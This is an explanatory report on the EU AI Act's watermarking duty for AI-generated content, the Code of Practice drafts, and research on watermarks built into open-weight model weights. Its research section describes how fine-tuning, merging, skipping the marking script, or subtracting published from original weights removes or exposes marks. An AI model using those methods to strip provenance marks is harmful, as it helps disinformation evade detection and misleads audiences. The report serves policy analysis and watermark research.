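# Open-weight models and watermark removal under the EU Code of Practice on AI-generated content

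## What Article 50 requires and why open weights make marks removable

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that offer generative AI systems to mark the systems' output so that software can recognise an image, a recording or a text as AI-generated. A person looking at a marked image will usually not see the mark. A mark can be signed information attached to the file, or a watermark, which is a faint signal in the content itself that a matching detector can find.

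Marking is fairly simple for a company that runs a model on its own computers. The user types a prompt, and the company's servers generate the picture, add the mark and send back the result. The user can try to damage the mark afterwards but can't stop the company from applying it.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers the network learned in training. People can then run the model on their own machines with their own code and leave out the step that adds the mark. They can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on new data, which can weaken a mark that the developer trained into the weights. The developer has no technical way to prevent either.

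### The marking duty

The current legal text, on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to ensure that outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art, but the marks do not have to be impossible to remove.

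The duty has exceptions for systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input, and for some law enforcement uses. The European Commission's Q&A page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, also excludes source code, very short strings and purely machine-to-machine output.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market by then had a grace period that ended on 2 December 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, but the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, handles systems built on general-purpose models where one company provides both the model and the system, and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. A start-up that builds an app on somebody else's downloaded model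 will therefore normally answer to a national authority.

### Who owes it

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under their own name or trademark, whether or not they charge for it. Supply to the market must be part of a commercial activity, but a free release can also be commercial.

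A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. Deployers do not have to add the machine-readable mark, but they have a separate duty to label deepfakes and some published text in a way people can perceive. In the European Commission's reading, the Act does not apply to someone who makes deepfakes at home and posts them on social media in a personal capacity, unless they regularly earn money from it.

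The distinction between a model and a system is harder to draw. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content or predictions. It does not define AI models in general, but it does define a general-purpose AI model as one that can perform a wide range of tasks and that others can build into their own products. According to Recital 97, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) conclude in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* that the developers of the models behind generative applications have no Article 50 duties as model developers. The European Commission (2026) also takes the view that the legal obligation to mark content applies only to providers of systems.

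On this reading, a laboratory that only uploads the weights of an image model has released a model and does not have to mark its output. If an app company downloads the weights and sells an image generator under its own brand, the app company is a provider and must mark the output. If the laboratory also runs its own image-generation website, it is a provider for that website and must mark the images generated there.

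In practice, it can be unclear who counts as the provider. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, puts a small interface on many model pages so that visitors can generate an image without downloading anything. The model's developer controls the model and can change the interface's settings, while Hugging Face supplies the interface and the computing power. Rijsbosch and colleagues think Hugging Face could arguably be the provider in some of these cases, but they do not consider the question settled.

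Article 50 also applies to open-source AI systems. Article 2(12) exempts AI systems under free and open-source licences from the Act, but Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) quotes its exclusions for high-risk systems and systems that fall under Article 5 (prohibited practices) or Article 50. The exemption would be hard to claim for many open-weight models anyway. Under *Recital 102*, a free and open-source licence lets users run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve the work, and some open-weight licences allow less than that. The European Commission (2026) devotes a section of its non-binding Guidelines on Article 50, published on 20 July 2026, to the open-source rule.

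Rijsbosch and colleagues praise lawmakers for keeping open-source systems under Article 50, because a few open developers supply so much of the market. This praise is in tension with their own legal analysis, because the duty applies to systems and those developers mostly release models for download.

### The Code of Practice

Article 50 leaves the technical detail to codes of practice, and Article 3 does not define "effective", "interoperable", "robust" or "reliable". The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, published on 10 June 2026, fills this gap. According to the European Commission's page on the Code, six independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting, and more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and national governments took part over three rounds of consultation. The experts changed what they asked of open-weight developers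 during the drafting.

Signing the Code is voluntary, adds no obligations beyond the Act, and brings mostly procedural benefits. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have assessed the Code as adequate, so signatories can rely on its measures to demonstrate compliance in every member state, although the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that doesn't sign has to justify its own methods to the authorities. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) warns that such a company may have to compare its methods with the Code's and may face more requests for information.

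By 18 November 2026, the Code's section for providers had 103 signatories, including Meta, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, all of which have released open-weight models. Developers who provide only models may also sign it, although Article 50(2) does not bind them.

Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, give the four requirements a working meaning:

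- Effective: people can get at a detection result and understand it. The Code attaches no number to this.
- Reliable: the detector can tell the provider's content from other content. Providers measure error rates on unaltered material and check how accuracy varies with its length, size and subject.
- Robust: detection still works after ordinary handling such as compression, cropping, paraphrasing, or printing and scanning. Providers must also assess deliberate attacks on the mark.
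- Interoperable: detection works across different companies' systems. Only signed metadata had usable standards when the Code came out, so signatories have until 2 February 2027 to adopt some way of making their watermark detectors work together.

The operations listed under robustness all act on content that already carries a mark. A person who runs downloaded weights without the marking step produces content that never had one, so a watermark's ability to survive edits such as cropping does not help.

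### Where a mark can be applied

Under the Code, most content should carry both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, because no single technique currently meets all four requirements. Plain text, which cannot carry metadata, needs only the watermark. Developers can apply these marks at four points, and someone who holds the weights has a different kind of control at each.

File metadata is information stored next to the content, such as a field naming the AI tool that made an image. The most prominent standard, C2PA, adds a cryptographic signature that lets others check whether anyone has altered the record. Metadata is easy to lose even without open weights, because social media platforms often strip it automatically. When a model runs on a personal computer, the user's own software writes the file, so the user decides whether the record exists. A signature also proves origin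 only as long as the signing key stays secret, which is impossible if the key ships with every download. Bontcheva and colleagues allow for this by requiring signatories to protect their keys except where the setting does not permit it, and they give local deployment as an example.

A separate program adds a post-hoc watermark after the model has generated the image. It changes the image slightly, in a pattern that a detector can read. Whoever runs the model chooses whether to run that program too.

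An inference-time watermark is added while the model generates its output. Diffusion image generators start from random noise and refine it step by step into a picture, and the code that runs the model can plant a known pattern in that starting noise. This ties the mark more closely to the picture than adding it afterwards does. But a person running the weights also controls the code that plants the pattern. The Code calls this technique "model watermarking", which is a little misleading because the weights themselves may carry no mark.

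The last place to put a mark is in the weights. In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the part of an image generator that turns its internal representation into a finished picture, so that every image came out with a hidden signature. This leaves no separate watermarking step for a user to skip, but the user still has a copy of the weights and can train them further, so the protection depends on how well the mark survives that training.

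The 2022 release of the image generator Stable Diffusion had its mark in the second of these places. With the weights, the developers published a sample program for generating images, the "reference sampling script". Their README file, in a copy on Hugging Face, lists two safeguards in that script: a filter for explicit images and an invisible watermark to help viewers identify the output as machine-made. In the supplement to their paper, Fernandez and colleagues identify the watermarking software, a public open-source library, and its method, which Rijsbosch and colleagues class as post-generation. The script added the watermark, so the weights could produce images without it. In the same README, the developers also pointed readers to Hugging Face's diffusers library as another way to run the model, and predicted that the community would develop that one more actively.

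### How common marking was before the duty applied

Rijsbosch and colleagues also tested whether 50 widely used image generators marked their output in practice. Ten were companies' own products running their own models, which the researchers found through Google Search. Thirty were the top results for "AI image generation" in Google Search and Apple's App Store. The last ten came from Hugging Face: the five most downloaded open-source image models with a built-in interface, and five trending "Spaces", small apps that users host on the site.

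They generated at least two images with each system, one from a neutral prompt ("A PhD student") and one from a prompt for an obvious deepfake. They then read each system's documentation and any available code, inspected the metadata, and ran the public detectors they could find. Nineteen systems, or 38%, had some machine-readable mark.

| Type of system | Tested | With a mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
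| Company's own model in its own product | 10 | 8 |
| Product built on another company's model | 15 | 6 |
| Open model or app on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| App that does not disclose its model | 15 | 3 |

The 38% includes five systems where the watermark appeared in only some of the images. Without them, the figure is 14 of 50, or 28%. Twelve of the 19 systems used metadata and eight used an invisible watermark, with Google's Gemini using both. Only nine systems had visible labels, and five of those let users avoid the label by ticking a box or paying.

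The five most downloaded open models all produced unmarked images through the Hugging Face interface. Two were Stable Diffusion versions 1.4 and 1.5, from the same family whose reference script had included a watermark. Stability AI watermarked images on its own website, DreamStudio, but its SDXL model on Hugging Face did not. The researchers also found the watermark from that open-source library in six systems whose providers had not disclosed it, but did not find it in many others built on models from the same developers. Some companies had probably left a default setting in place, while others had used code that lacked it.

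These figures are uncertain. The researchers could have missed watermarks that have no public detector, and some metadata may have been lost where a system offered no download button. They were not testing compliance, since the duty did not yet apply. The sample also does not include anyone running weights at home. Even the Hugging Face systems were online services, where someone other than the user could have added a mark.

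When systems built on another company's model named that model, it nearly always came from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs. Rijsbosch and colleagues see this concentration as an opportunity. If those few developers built robust watermarks into the generation process, downstream companies would have to act to remove a mark, whereas they now have to act to add one. The researchers do not expect this to stop people with malicious intent, especially as models become small enough to run at home.

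## Research on watermarks stored in model weights, 2023 to 2026

Because users can skip any separate watermarking step, researchers have tried since 2023 to train or edit models so that the weights themselves produce the watermark. This works well in unmodified models. But people routinely fine-tune, compress and combine open models, and nobody has yet found a watermark that reliably stays detectable after these changes.

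### How an ordinary text watermark works

Most of the text methods build on KGW, a 2023 watermark that does need extra code. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) describes how KGW uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to select a fraction γ of the vocabulary as favoured tokens. The code that runs the model adds a fixed bonus δ to their scores. A bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of a favoured token against an unfavoured one by e², or about 7.4.

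The detector does not need the model. It uses the key to work out which tokens were favoured at each step and counts how many of them appear. For a text of T tokens, g of them favoured, it computes

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

The numerator is the number of favoured tokens above the count expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the chance count. With γ = 0.25, an unmarked text of 200 tokens has about 50 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6. If the detector counts 80, then z ≈ 4.9, a score that about one in two million unmarked texts would reach. A detector set to allow false alarms on 1% of unmarked texts would flag any text of this length with 65 or more favoured tokens.

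If someone downloads the same model and runs it without the marking code, the count drops back to about 50 and z to about 0. A longer text does not help detection, because there is no surplus to add up.

### Putting the mark into the weights

The earliest weight-embedded method is Stable Signature, an image watermark that Fernandez and colleagues introduced in 2023. Its fine-tuned image decoder hides a fixed string of bits, the signature, in every picture. Fernandez's thesis, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), describes a detector in which a separate, previously trained network reads the bits from a picture and a statistical test checks whether they match the signature. An unmarked picture would match about half the bits by chance. The detector needs the reading network and the signature, but not the generator.

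Each new bit string requires training a new decoder. *METR* (2024), a paper on another image watermark, calls this infeasible for a service that wants a separate message for each of millions of users. This limitation matters less for an open release, where everyone downloads the same file, so the mark can identify the model but not the person who ran it.

For text, Gu, Li and colleagues trained one model to imitate another that was running with a watermark, a method called watermark distillation (*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, 2023). The imitating model can learn from the other model's finished text or learn to match that model's probabilities for each next token. After training, it prefers the tokens the watermark favours without any marking code. The ordinary detector still works and needs only the key and the text.

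Strong watermarks transferred well, while subtler ones that distort the text less were harder to learn and came out weaker. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) later measured this weakening on Llama-3-8B, Meta's open-weight language model with eight billion parameters. The probability that a detector scores a random marked text above a random unmarked one was 0.99 for the model with marking code and 0.84 for the model that had learned to imitate it.

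*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) describes a watermark added by editing the weights directly, without training. A language model's last layer can include a bias for each token, a constant that raises or lowers that token's score in every context. The method adds a small random number to each bias and keeps the list of these numbers as the key. To check a text, the detector adds up the numbers for the distinct tokens in it. The total should be near zero for unrelated text and clearly positive for marked text. The detector needs the key and roughly 300 tokens.

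Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, put the random noise in a layer inside the network instead. There are no favoured tokens to count here. The detector computes a gradient, which is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the text more probable, and checks whether it lines up with the secret noise:

ψ = ⟨ξ, ∇ log p(y)⟩ / (σ‖∇ log p(y)‖)

Here ξ is the noise, σ is its standard deviation and p(y) is the probability that the original model assigns to text y. For any text written independently of the key, ψ follows a standard normal distribution. The developer can therefore set the false-alarm rate in advance, and that rate applies to both human writing and other models' output. However, detection requires the key, the model's weights and a gradient calculation for each text.

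Two later methods made the signal much stronger. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) trained a GaussMark model further, with the detector's statistic as the reward. At a 1% false-alarm rate, detection on the older Llama-2-7B rose from 71% to 98%, and the text quality measures barely changed. OpenStamp, by Bakshi and colleagues, builds an approximation of KGW into the last layer. It mixes a fixed set of lists of favoured tokens according to the meaning of the preceding text. Its detector compares how probable a text is under the marked model and under the unmarked original, so it has to run both.

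OpenStamp reached at least 99.9% detection on Llama-2-7B, while GaussMark and distilled KGW reached 45–55% at comparable text quality. (Zhao and colleagues measured 71% for GaussMark on the same model, so results depend heavily on the settings.) After another language model paraphrased the text, which the Code counts as ordinary handling, detection was 91% for OpenStamp and 55% for GaussMark. However, OpenStamp's typical score for unmarked text varies with where the text came from, so the developer can't calculate one false-alarm rate that holds for all texts.

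### What ordinary changes do to the mark

High detection rates on the original release are of limited use if the mark disappears from the versions people run. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "durability" for how well a mark withstands common changes to the model. They tested fine-tuning, quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision to save memory), pruning (setting some weights to zero) and merging (combining the weights of two models into one).

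Llama-2-7B was watermarked with each method, modified, and then used to generate 100 passages of 200 tokens that continued the openings of news articles. The detectors were set to allow 5% false alarms, so a detection rate near 5% means the watermark is gone.

| Change to the marked model | Distilled KGW | Secret biases | GaussMark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Quantised to 4 bits (NF4 method) | 98% | 99% | 97% |
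| Half of the weights pruned (WANDA method) | 100% | not tested | 97% |
| Merged equally with the unmarked original | 50% | 93% | 68% |
| Fine-tuned on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 24% | 48% |
| Fine-tuned on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 23% | 29% |
| Fine-tuned on maths, 2,500 steps | 55% | 51% | 66% |

Each cell covers only 100 passages, so differences of a few points mean little, but the overall pattern is clear. Quantisation and pruning methods are designed to preserve the model's behaviour, and they also preserve the watermark. Fine-tuning on general web text removes most of the watermark signal within 500 steps.

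Xue and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on ordinary text removes the watermark because such text contains favoured and unfavoured tokens in their natural proportions, so the model gradually loses its bias towards the favoured ones. When they fine-tuned a watermarked model on watermarked text instead, the watermark remained. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents can therefore erase the watermark without knowing it was there.

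The maths row looks better than it should because the test passages were news, not maths. Detection was much lower when Gloaguen and colleagues tested the same kind of model on maths. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After fine-tuning on a particular subject or language, detection fell from about 98% to 15–25% on text in that subject or language and to 28–40% on other text, at a 1% false-alarm rate.

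Bakshi and colleagues found the same pattern after fine-tuning Llama-2-7B to follow instructions, the step that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. OpenStamp remained detectable in every news passage but in only 70% of the answers to instructions. Distilled KGW remained detectable in 95% of the news passages and 9% of the answers. The watermark thus tends to be weakest in the kind of text that people modified the model to produce.

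Developers can improve durability by preparing for these changes during training. One approach is to train on more marked text. Gloaguen and colleagues tried this with GPT-2, a small, old language model, using about 9 billion tokens instead of 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the detection rate was 63% instead of 47%, with false alarms held at 1%. That is a modest gain for over 200 times the data, and the researchers doubt that it is affordable for large models.

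Xue and colleagues trained their model to resist the kind of weight change that erases the watermark. On Llama-3-8B, their method's detection rate started at 92%, with 1% false alarms. It fell to 43% after 300 steps of maths fine-tuning and 17% after 1,500, compared with 22% and 8% for the best earlier methods in the same test. MarkTune's watermark fades no faster than GaussMark's during fine-tuning, and it starts from a higher level.

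Training a watermark before release to survive later changes to the model has helped most with merging. Hugging Face hosts more than 40,000 merged models. When Scharff and colleagues merged a watermarked model in equal parts with its unmarked original, GaussMark's detection rate fell from about 89% to 34%. Their method simulates a merge at every training step and trains the model to keep the watermark through it. With one common merging technique, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average compared with ordinary distillation. They also merged a maths version and a German version of the same watermarked model, and the watermark was easier to detect in the result than in either parent. Merging related models can therefore restore some of the detectability lost in fine-tuning, if the released model had this training.

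The most recent results are from *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard, November 2026), which tested OpenStamp on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B using 64-token passages and a strict detection threshold. Detection was 95% for the unchanged Llama model and 85% for Mistral, and it stayed about the same after 8-bit quantisation and after pruning 30% of the weights. It fell to 29% for Llama and 12% for Mistral after 500 steps of fine-tuning on about two million tokens of web text with LoRA, a low-compute technique that trains small add-on matrices.

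The fine-tuning weakened the mark without altering the layer that holds it, by changing the signals that layer receives from the rest of the network. The average evidence per token in the Llama model's output dropped by 0.21 units, or about 13.5 units over 64 tokens. A text needs 4.6 units to count as marked.

Some of the watermark signal remained. The detector scores a random text from the fine-tuned Llama model higher than a random text from the unmarked original 97.5% of the time. A lower threshold would therefore catch many of the marked texts it missed, but would also cause more false alarms. Shekhar and colleagues also derived a mathematical upper limit on the share of marked texts that the detector can miss. This limit was 100% for every model they tested, so it does not rule out the detector missing every marked text.

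All of these durability tests used language models with at most eight billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to much larger models or to image and audio generators. Xue and colleagues tested a compatible watermark on one image generator and detected 90% of its images with a 1% false alarm rate, but they measured this before any change to the weights.

### Deliberate removal and the "unremovable" proof

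The losses described so far are accidental, but someone can use the same tools to try to remove a watermark deliberately, and the technical difference may be small. Gloaguen and colleagues treat fine-tuning on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, as an ordinary change, while Bakshi and colleagues use it to simulate an attack. In the test by Bakshi and colleagues, every watermark became harder to detect as training went on, although OpenStamp held up best.

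Another attack that Bakshi and colleagues tried left the model close to useless, even after 800 million tokens of repair training. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a reference model predicts the text, was 352, compared with 15 for the watermarked model.

Christ and colleagues prove that their watermark is "unremovable", but only against a narrow kind of attacker. This attacker has the marked weights and limited knowledge of what good text looks like. The proof models that limited knowledge as a normal distribution over the original weights, centred on the marked ones, so the attacker has no hint of the direction in which the original weights lie. The attacker may change only the biases in the last layer, and the proof measures damage to the model by how far these biases are from their original values.

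Under these assumptions, removing the watermark requires a much larger change to the model's biases than adding it. For a vocabulary of n tokens, the change needed to add the mark grows like √n. The change needed to remove it grows at least like n/√(log n), which is larger by a factor of nearly √n and enough to ruin the model.

Their experiments on two models from the OPT family fit the theory. The strongest attack they tried reduced detection to 50% only when the text's quality score had fallen to 0 out of 100. Yet in tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, 500 steps of plain fine-tuning reduced detection of the same kind of watermark to 24%, and perplexity improved slightly, from 7.5 to 7.1.

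These results are compatible because fine-tuning breaks the assumptions about the attacker. The training data supply the knowledge of good text that the attacker is assumed to lack, and the training can change every layer. Christ and colleagues acknowledge that no watermark can withstand someone who knows enough to train an unmarked model, and they leave attackers who alter other parts of the network to future work. Gloaguen and colleagues also note that no prominent open model has biases in its last layer, so a developer would have to add them, and a user could easily spot and disable them.

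### The key inside the published weights

When a company runs KGW on its own servers, the key stays there, but a developer who publishes watermarked weights also publishes information closely related to the key. GaussMark adds secret noise to the original weights, so anyone who has both the original and published weights can subtract one from the other to recover the key. OpenStamp has the same property, so in both methods the key is secret only as long as the original weights are.

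Bakshi and colleagues accept this condition. In their setup, the developer releases only the marked version, keeps the original private and offers detection as an online service. They add that the method does not suit models whose original weights are already public. Yet they released marked versions of four popular open models, and anyone can download the unmarked originals. Those versions are useful for research, but they can't show that the key would stay secret. For the same reason, a developer can't protect an existing open model by publishing a marked copy.

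Distillation avoids the subtraction problem because its key is a rule for choosing tokens, not a set of changes to the weights. But a public copy of the original, unmarked model is just as damaging, since people can use it instead of the marked one. Even without the original, anyone can generate as much marked text as they like and look for patterns in it. Gloaguen and colleagues say that distilled watermarks inherit this weakness from the watermarks they imitate, so outsiders may be able to tell that a mark is present without the key.

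Secrecy also makes it harder for others to check texts for the watermark. Releasing a detector that anyone could run would expose the key, and for OpenStamp the unmarked model too, because the detector would have to include them. If the developer keeps the detector private, people have to send their texts to the developer and trust the answer.

To trace a text of unknown origin, a person would have to ask each developer in turn. Xue and colleagues found that their detectors can tell marked models apart. Each flagged 91–92% of its own model's output and at most 1.3% of the output of two other marked models. But if 100 developers each ran an independent detector with a 1% false-alarm rate, an unmarked text would have a 63% chance of triggering at least one.

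Gloaguen and colleagues consider forgery a smaller worry for open-weight models than for closed ones. A forger who wants harmful text with a company's watermark does not need the key, because they can generate the text by running the company's open model on their own computer. A positive detection result is therefore evidence of which model produced a text, but the developer may have had nothing to do with producing it.

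## How the Code's drafts treated open-weight models, December 2025 to June 2026

The first draft of the Code would have required open-weight developers who signed it to train a watermark into their models' weights, although no known watermark of this kind reliably survives fine-tuning. The second draft dropped this measure, and the final text only encourages developers to apply marks at the model level. The six chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting gave only the general reason that parts of the first draft went beyond the AI Act.

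The table compares what each text required of signatories.

| Subject | First draft, December 2025 | Second draft, March 2026 | Final Code, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watermark trained into open weights | Required | No such measure | No such measure |
| Marking by model developers in general | Required | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| Detector for a model's output | Required | Encouraged | Encouraged |
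| Detection that needs no mark | Required of model developers | Optional | Optional |
| Ban on removing marks | Required, with no open-source exception | Required, but open-licence releases need only alert users | Covers metadata only, and open-source releases need only alert users |
| Marking tools from other organisations | Supplier must take responsibility for compliance | Supplier must have joined the Code and shown compliance | No such condition |
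| Secrecy of signing keys | No rule | Required | Required unless the setting makes it impossible |

### The first draft

*First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues) addressed open-weight models mainly in Measure 1.3, which required signatories that release open weights to use "structural marking techniques encoded in the weights during model training". The draft's glossary defined structural marking as an imperceptible watermark embedded during training or at inference, but Measure 1.3 accepted only watermarks embedded during training, so a sample script that adds a watermark, like the one released with Stable Diffusion in 2022, would not have been enough.

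In the same glossary entry, the drafters conceded that the security of such a mark in a downloadable model is "inherently limited", because the key "must at least implicitly be shipped with the model". GaussMark is an example, because its key is noise added to the weights.

The drafters said they wanted the mark to help companies that build products on open models comply with Measure 2.2. But that measure is about detectors and applies to model developers, so the cross-reference may have been a mistake. The drafters also loosely defined an open-weight model as one whose "weights, code, and parameters" are public, so a developer who published the weights but kept the code private could have argued that Measure 1.3 did not apply.

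Other measures applied to all signatories that provided models, open or closed. They had to mark their models' output (Measure 1.4) and supply a detector for it (2.2) before putting the model on the market. They also had to provide forensic detection (2.3), which needs no mark because it looks for traces that a generator leaves in its output. This could be useful for open-weight models, because it might still work after a user has skipped or removed every mark. Signatories' acceptable use policy, terms or documentation had to prohibit removing marks (1.5).

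### The second draft

The European Commission (2026) presented the second draft, published on 5 March, as simpler, more flexible and less of a compliance burden. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) explained in *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that they had turned elements "identified as going beyond the scope of the AI Act obligations" into voluntary measures.

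This accurately describes what happened to model-level marking, detectors and forensic detection. But the drafters deleted Measure 1.3 instead of making it voluntary. They also deleted the glossary entries for open-weight models and structural marking, and kept only a general encouragement to model providers to apply marks at the model level. They did not say whether doubts about the technology played a part. They thanked industry, universities, civil society, member states and members of the European Parliament for their feedback, but did not attribute the change to any of them.

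The ban on removing marks now had an exception for systems and models under "free and open licenses". For these, signatories only had to use the documentation to alert users to the requirement.

Another change would have put open-source projects at a disadvantage. Signatories could have used another organisation's marking tools only if that organisation had signed the Code and shown the authorities that its tools complied. This would have ruled out an open-source watermarking library whose volunteer maintainers had not signed. The same condition applied to marks built into a model, so a company building on an open model could have used the developer's watermark only if the developer had also signed. This worked against the draft's own efforts to encourage model developers to add marks.

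### The final text

The final Code dropped that condition. Signatories who use open-source marking tools have to document only what is not already public. They can rely on a model developer's tests, but they remain responsible for the result.

Bontcheva and colleagues also defined the Code's key verbs. "Will" introduces a measure that signatories must follow, and "encouraged" introduces a voluntary recommendation. Model developers are encouraged to watermark at the model level and to make the watermark easy to integrate when other companies run the model. The second draft listed training among the stages at which signatories could embed a watermark. The final text gives only two examples, marking after generation and marking at inference, but does not rule out others. A developer could therefore follow the recommendation by publishing marking code alongside the weights, and users could delete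 that code.

The removal clause became narrower and now covers only metadata, so it contains no request that users of an open model leave a watermark in place. In the clause, the drafters acknowledge that nobody can guarantee downstream compliance. Open-source releases need only alert users to a "best practice", which the second draft called a "requirement".

A new provision bars all signatories from offering or promoting tools whose purpose is to circumvent machine-readable marks, including watermarks. It would cover a program made to strip watermarks, but probably not general fine-tuning software, which has many other uses, even though fine-tuning can remove a watermark from a model.

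The exception for signing keys was also new. The second draft required signatories to keep private keys confidential in all circumstances, which was hardly possible for a developer whose software signs files on users' own computers.

Forensic detection stayed optional because the drafters did not consider it mature enough to meet the Act's requirements. Signatories who offer it may limit access to verified experts, such as fact-checkers and researchers.

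If a developer who provides only models signs the Code, its commitments apply to the model "as appropriate". It is unclear how much this adds for a developer who only publishes weights, since the provision directly addressing marking by model developers is a recommendation.

### The case for a binding duty

WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works on video and AI, took part in both of the Code's working groups. People who run open weights privately were one of its central concerns. In its January comments on the first draft, it argued that once the weights are public, anyone can generate content outside the law's scope, so developers have to add the mark during training.

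In April, after the second draft dropped Measure 1.3, WITNESS (2026) asked the drafters to restore it with the same wording. It argued that without the measure, output from closed commercial systems would carry marks, but individuals using open weights would have no obligation at any point, and people who deliberately spread disinformation would face "zero friction".

The gap exists because the Act does not apply to personal, non-professional use. When someone runs a model at home, only a mark built into the weights would appear in the output without that person choosing to add it.

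There is less evidence about how much harm the gap causes. Shortly before the marking duty took effect in August, WITNESS (2026) called the lack of a binding rule "a major gap" because some of the most harmful AI content often comes from open-weight models, but it gave no figures. Rijsbosch and colleagues showed that unmarked images are easy to get from popular open models, but they did not measure how people use them.

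WITNESS also pointed out that marking does little about some serious harms. People often create and share non-consensual sexual images in private, and a label does little to protect the person shown.

Marking only some AI content could also mislead people. In April, WITNESS warned that mixing labelled and unlabelled AI content would affect how much audiences trust the unlabelled material. It was writing about visible labels, but machine-readable marks could have a similar effect. If people come to expect a mark on AI-generated images, they may be more likely to mistake an unmarked image from an open model for a photograph.

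### Whether the technology is good enough

WITNESS reported that the open-source community's objections were mainly about technical feasibility and the limits of marks in the weights. *Making AI transparency work* (2026), published in May by the law firm Clifford Chance, raised related doubts about imperceptible watermarks in general. It cited the limited reliability and maturity of available methods, the difficulty of integrating other companies' models, and the computing and operational burden.

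The fine-tuning tests on text watermarks support the objection about weights. WITNESS called the objections legitimate and accepted that current techniques do not fully resist aggressive fine-tuning or merging. It argued that imperfect techniques still make watermarks harder to remove, and saw their limits as a reason to invest in better ones.

This reply is convincing for people who run a marked model unchanged or in compressed form, since their output would usually be detectable whether or not they knew about the mark. It is less convincing for the disinformation groups that WITNESS was most worried about. A binding duty would mostly affect people who were not trying to hide anything, because these groups have a reason to fine-tune the mark away and can also pick one of the many open models already published without one.

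WITNESS proposed that the original developer add the mark during training, that fine-tuners preserve it where technically feasible, and that hosting platforms make sure the models they distribute keep or receive a mark.

The fine-tuners' part is difficult, because most of the documents they train on carry no watermark, and training on them can erase the model's mark by accident. Platforms would need access to the original developer's detector to check whether an uploaded model still carried its mark, and sharing some detectors exposes the watermark key.

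### Removal bans and open licences

A binding condition against removing a mark would take away part of the freedom to change a work that free and open-source licences grant.

The first draft allowed developers to put the prohibition in their documentation instead of changing their licences. In January, WITNESS rejected claims that the measure was out of scope or unduly burdensome, pointing out that it concerned only terms, policies and documentation and did not require anyone to guarantee that marks would stay in place. But a prohibition in the documentation might have had little legal force if the licence allowed the prohibited change. The notice in the later texts avoids this conflict but requires very little of users.

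Open-source companies have made the licensing argument in more detail about California's AI Transparency Act. In June 2026, the code-sharing site GitHub joined Black Forest Labs, Hugging Face and Mozilla in asking for changes to a bill that would amend the law. The bill would require developers to revoke a user's licence if the user did not meet certain obligations. The companies objected that open-source licences are meant to be perpetual and irrevocable, so that people can build on shared code without fear of losing the right to use it. They also argued that the law already covers developers who modify and deploy AI systems directly. They recommended the EU Code's approach instead, in which a notice in the documentation is enough.

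The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that defends free-software licences, disagreed. It called the Californian law good on balance and accused the companies of using "misdirection and disinformation" about its effect on free software. In a template letter to state senators, it added that none of the companies currently releases a complete generative AI system under an open-source licence.

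The Californian dispute applies only partly to the EU. None of the three texts of the Code required developers to revoke licences, and the EU's lighter rule covers models as well as complete systems. But the Conservancy's point about licences still matters in Europe, because the lighter rule applies only to releases under free and open-source licences. A signatory that releases an open-weight system under a more restrictive licence still has to prohibit metadata removal.

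### Who bears the cost

The argument about small developers predates the Code. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* (2023) presented a policy paper written with Creative Commons, EleutherAI, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future while the AI Act was still a proposal. The coalition feared that the Act might treat upstream open-source projects as commercial products or deployed AI systems, which it considered incompatible with open-source development and the needs of individual developers and non-profit research organisations.

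Measure 1.3 would have placed this kind of burden on small developers who signed, since it made no exception for them. Its wording also seemed to exclude some of the cheaper methods. The measure called for marks encoded "during model training", for example, but Christ and colleagues add their watermark by editing a finished model.

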